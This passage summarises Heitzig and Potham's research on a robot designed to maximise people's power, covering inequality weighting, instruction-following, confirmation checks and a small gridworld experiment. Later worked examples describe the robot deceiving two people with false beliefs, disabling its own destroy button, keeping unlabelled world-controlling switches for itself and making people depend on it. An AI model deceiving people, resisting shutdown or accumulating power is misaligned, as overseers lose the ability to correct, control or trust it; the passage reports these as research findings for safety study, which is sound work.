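Suppose two people each have two sure options. Each person's term is 1/2, so the total is 1. If the robot leaves the first person with only one option, her term alone is 1, so the total rises above 1 however many options the second person gains. Heitzig and Potham wanted this result, which protects a person's last choice, and they connect it with the idea of minimal individual rights.

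This protection holds only when the robot trades one person's options for one other person's. If three people start with two options each, the total is 1.5. The robot can reduce the first person to one option and still lower the total if the other two each end up with more than four.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) give the general rule. If we replace 1/X with 1/X^ξ, where ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality, the robot won't take away a person's last choice to benefit up to 2^ξ − 1 others who each start with two options. Protecting one person against gains for eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. At that setting, the robot would give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful people in the world.

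### How such a robot would behave

Most of the evidence about this robot comes from small worked examples. In one, it can do task A or task B but doesn't know which the person wants. If it does one of them, her power is 0 bits. If it offers two unlabelled buttons and secretly plans to respond to them, she can only guess, and her power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, her power rises to 1 bit, provided she chooses perfectly. So the robot has a reason to follow instructions even though nobody told it to.

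It also has a reason to check them. For a person who makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and slightly prefers quick results, the 2025 paper finds that the robot should ask for confirmation twice before obeying. The 2026 paper corrects this to once. The earlier formula discounts for delay only in the rounds that have to be repeated, while the later one discounts the first round too. The robot should still check, but the number of checks depends on how the discount is defined.

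In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a robot and a simulated person shared a small grid, with a locked door between the person and her goal. Without being told her goal, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. That is encouraging, but a grid with one door and one person is a very easy test. Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large environments with real people and for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

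Less reassuringly, the robot may deceive people if false beliefs would make them more powerful. Suppose two people each do best by cooperating when they expect the other not to. With accurate beliefs, one has a success rate of 1 and the other 1/3. If the robot convinces both that the other won't cooperate, they both cooperate and each has a success rate of 3/4. The robot prefers this because it raises the power of the person who would have had less.

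The robot may also refuse to let people destroy it. In one worked case, a person can achieve about 100 goals with the robot's help, and the robot expects a 1 per cent chance at each step that she will press its pause button and a 1 per cent chance that she will press its destroy button. It disables the destroy button, but leaves the pause button working unless she could achieve hardly anything without the robot's help. If the chance that she would destroy it were only 0.1 per cent, it would leave both buttons working as long as she could achieve at least 92 goals on her own. The robot protects itself because its destruction would permanently reduce what she can do, not because it values its own survival.

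A measure of people's power doesn't limit the robot's power either. In another example, the robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that people can read. The robot hands over the labelled switches people can read and keeps the rest, because they are no use to people and handing them over would delay the next box. People gain power with every box, but the robot gains more. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is growing too. Anyone who thinks it is a problem would need a separate limit on the robot's power and an answer to Armstrong's objection.

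Their 2026 paper derives most of the formulas from explicit axioms but adds no new experiments. They plan a companion paper on estimating the measure at larger scales and testing it. They also suggest a compromise in which the robot gives more weight to the goals it thinks people really have. This would make the robot more like an ordinary assistant but would also bring back the risk of misjudging what people want.

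People's scores include goals that they can achieve only with the robot's help, so a robot could raise the scores by making people depend on it. Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot should plan as if it had some chance of breaking down or turning against people. Suppose one plan lets a person achieve 100 goals while the robot works and only one if it fails, and another lets her achieve 20 while it works and 15 if it fails. If we ignore the adjustment for time, a robot that plans as if it will never fail chooses the first plan, and one that plans as if it will be out of action more than about 4 per cent of the time chooses the second.
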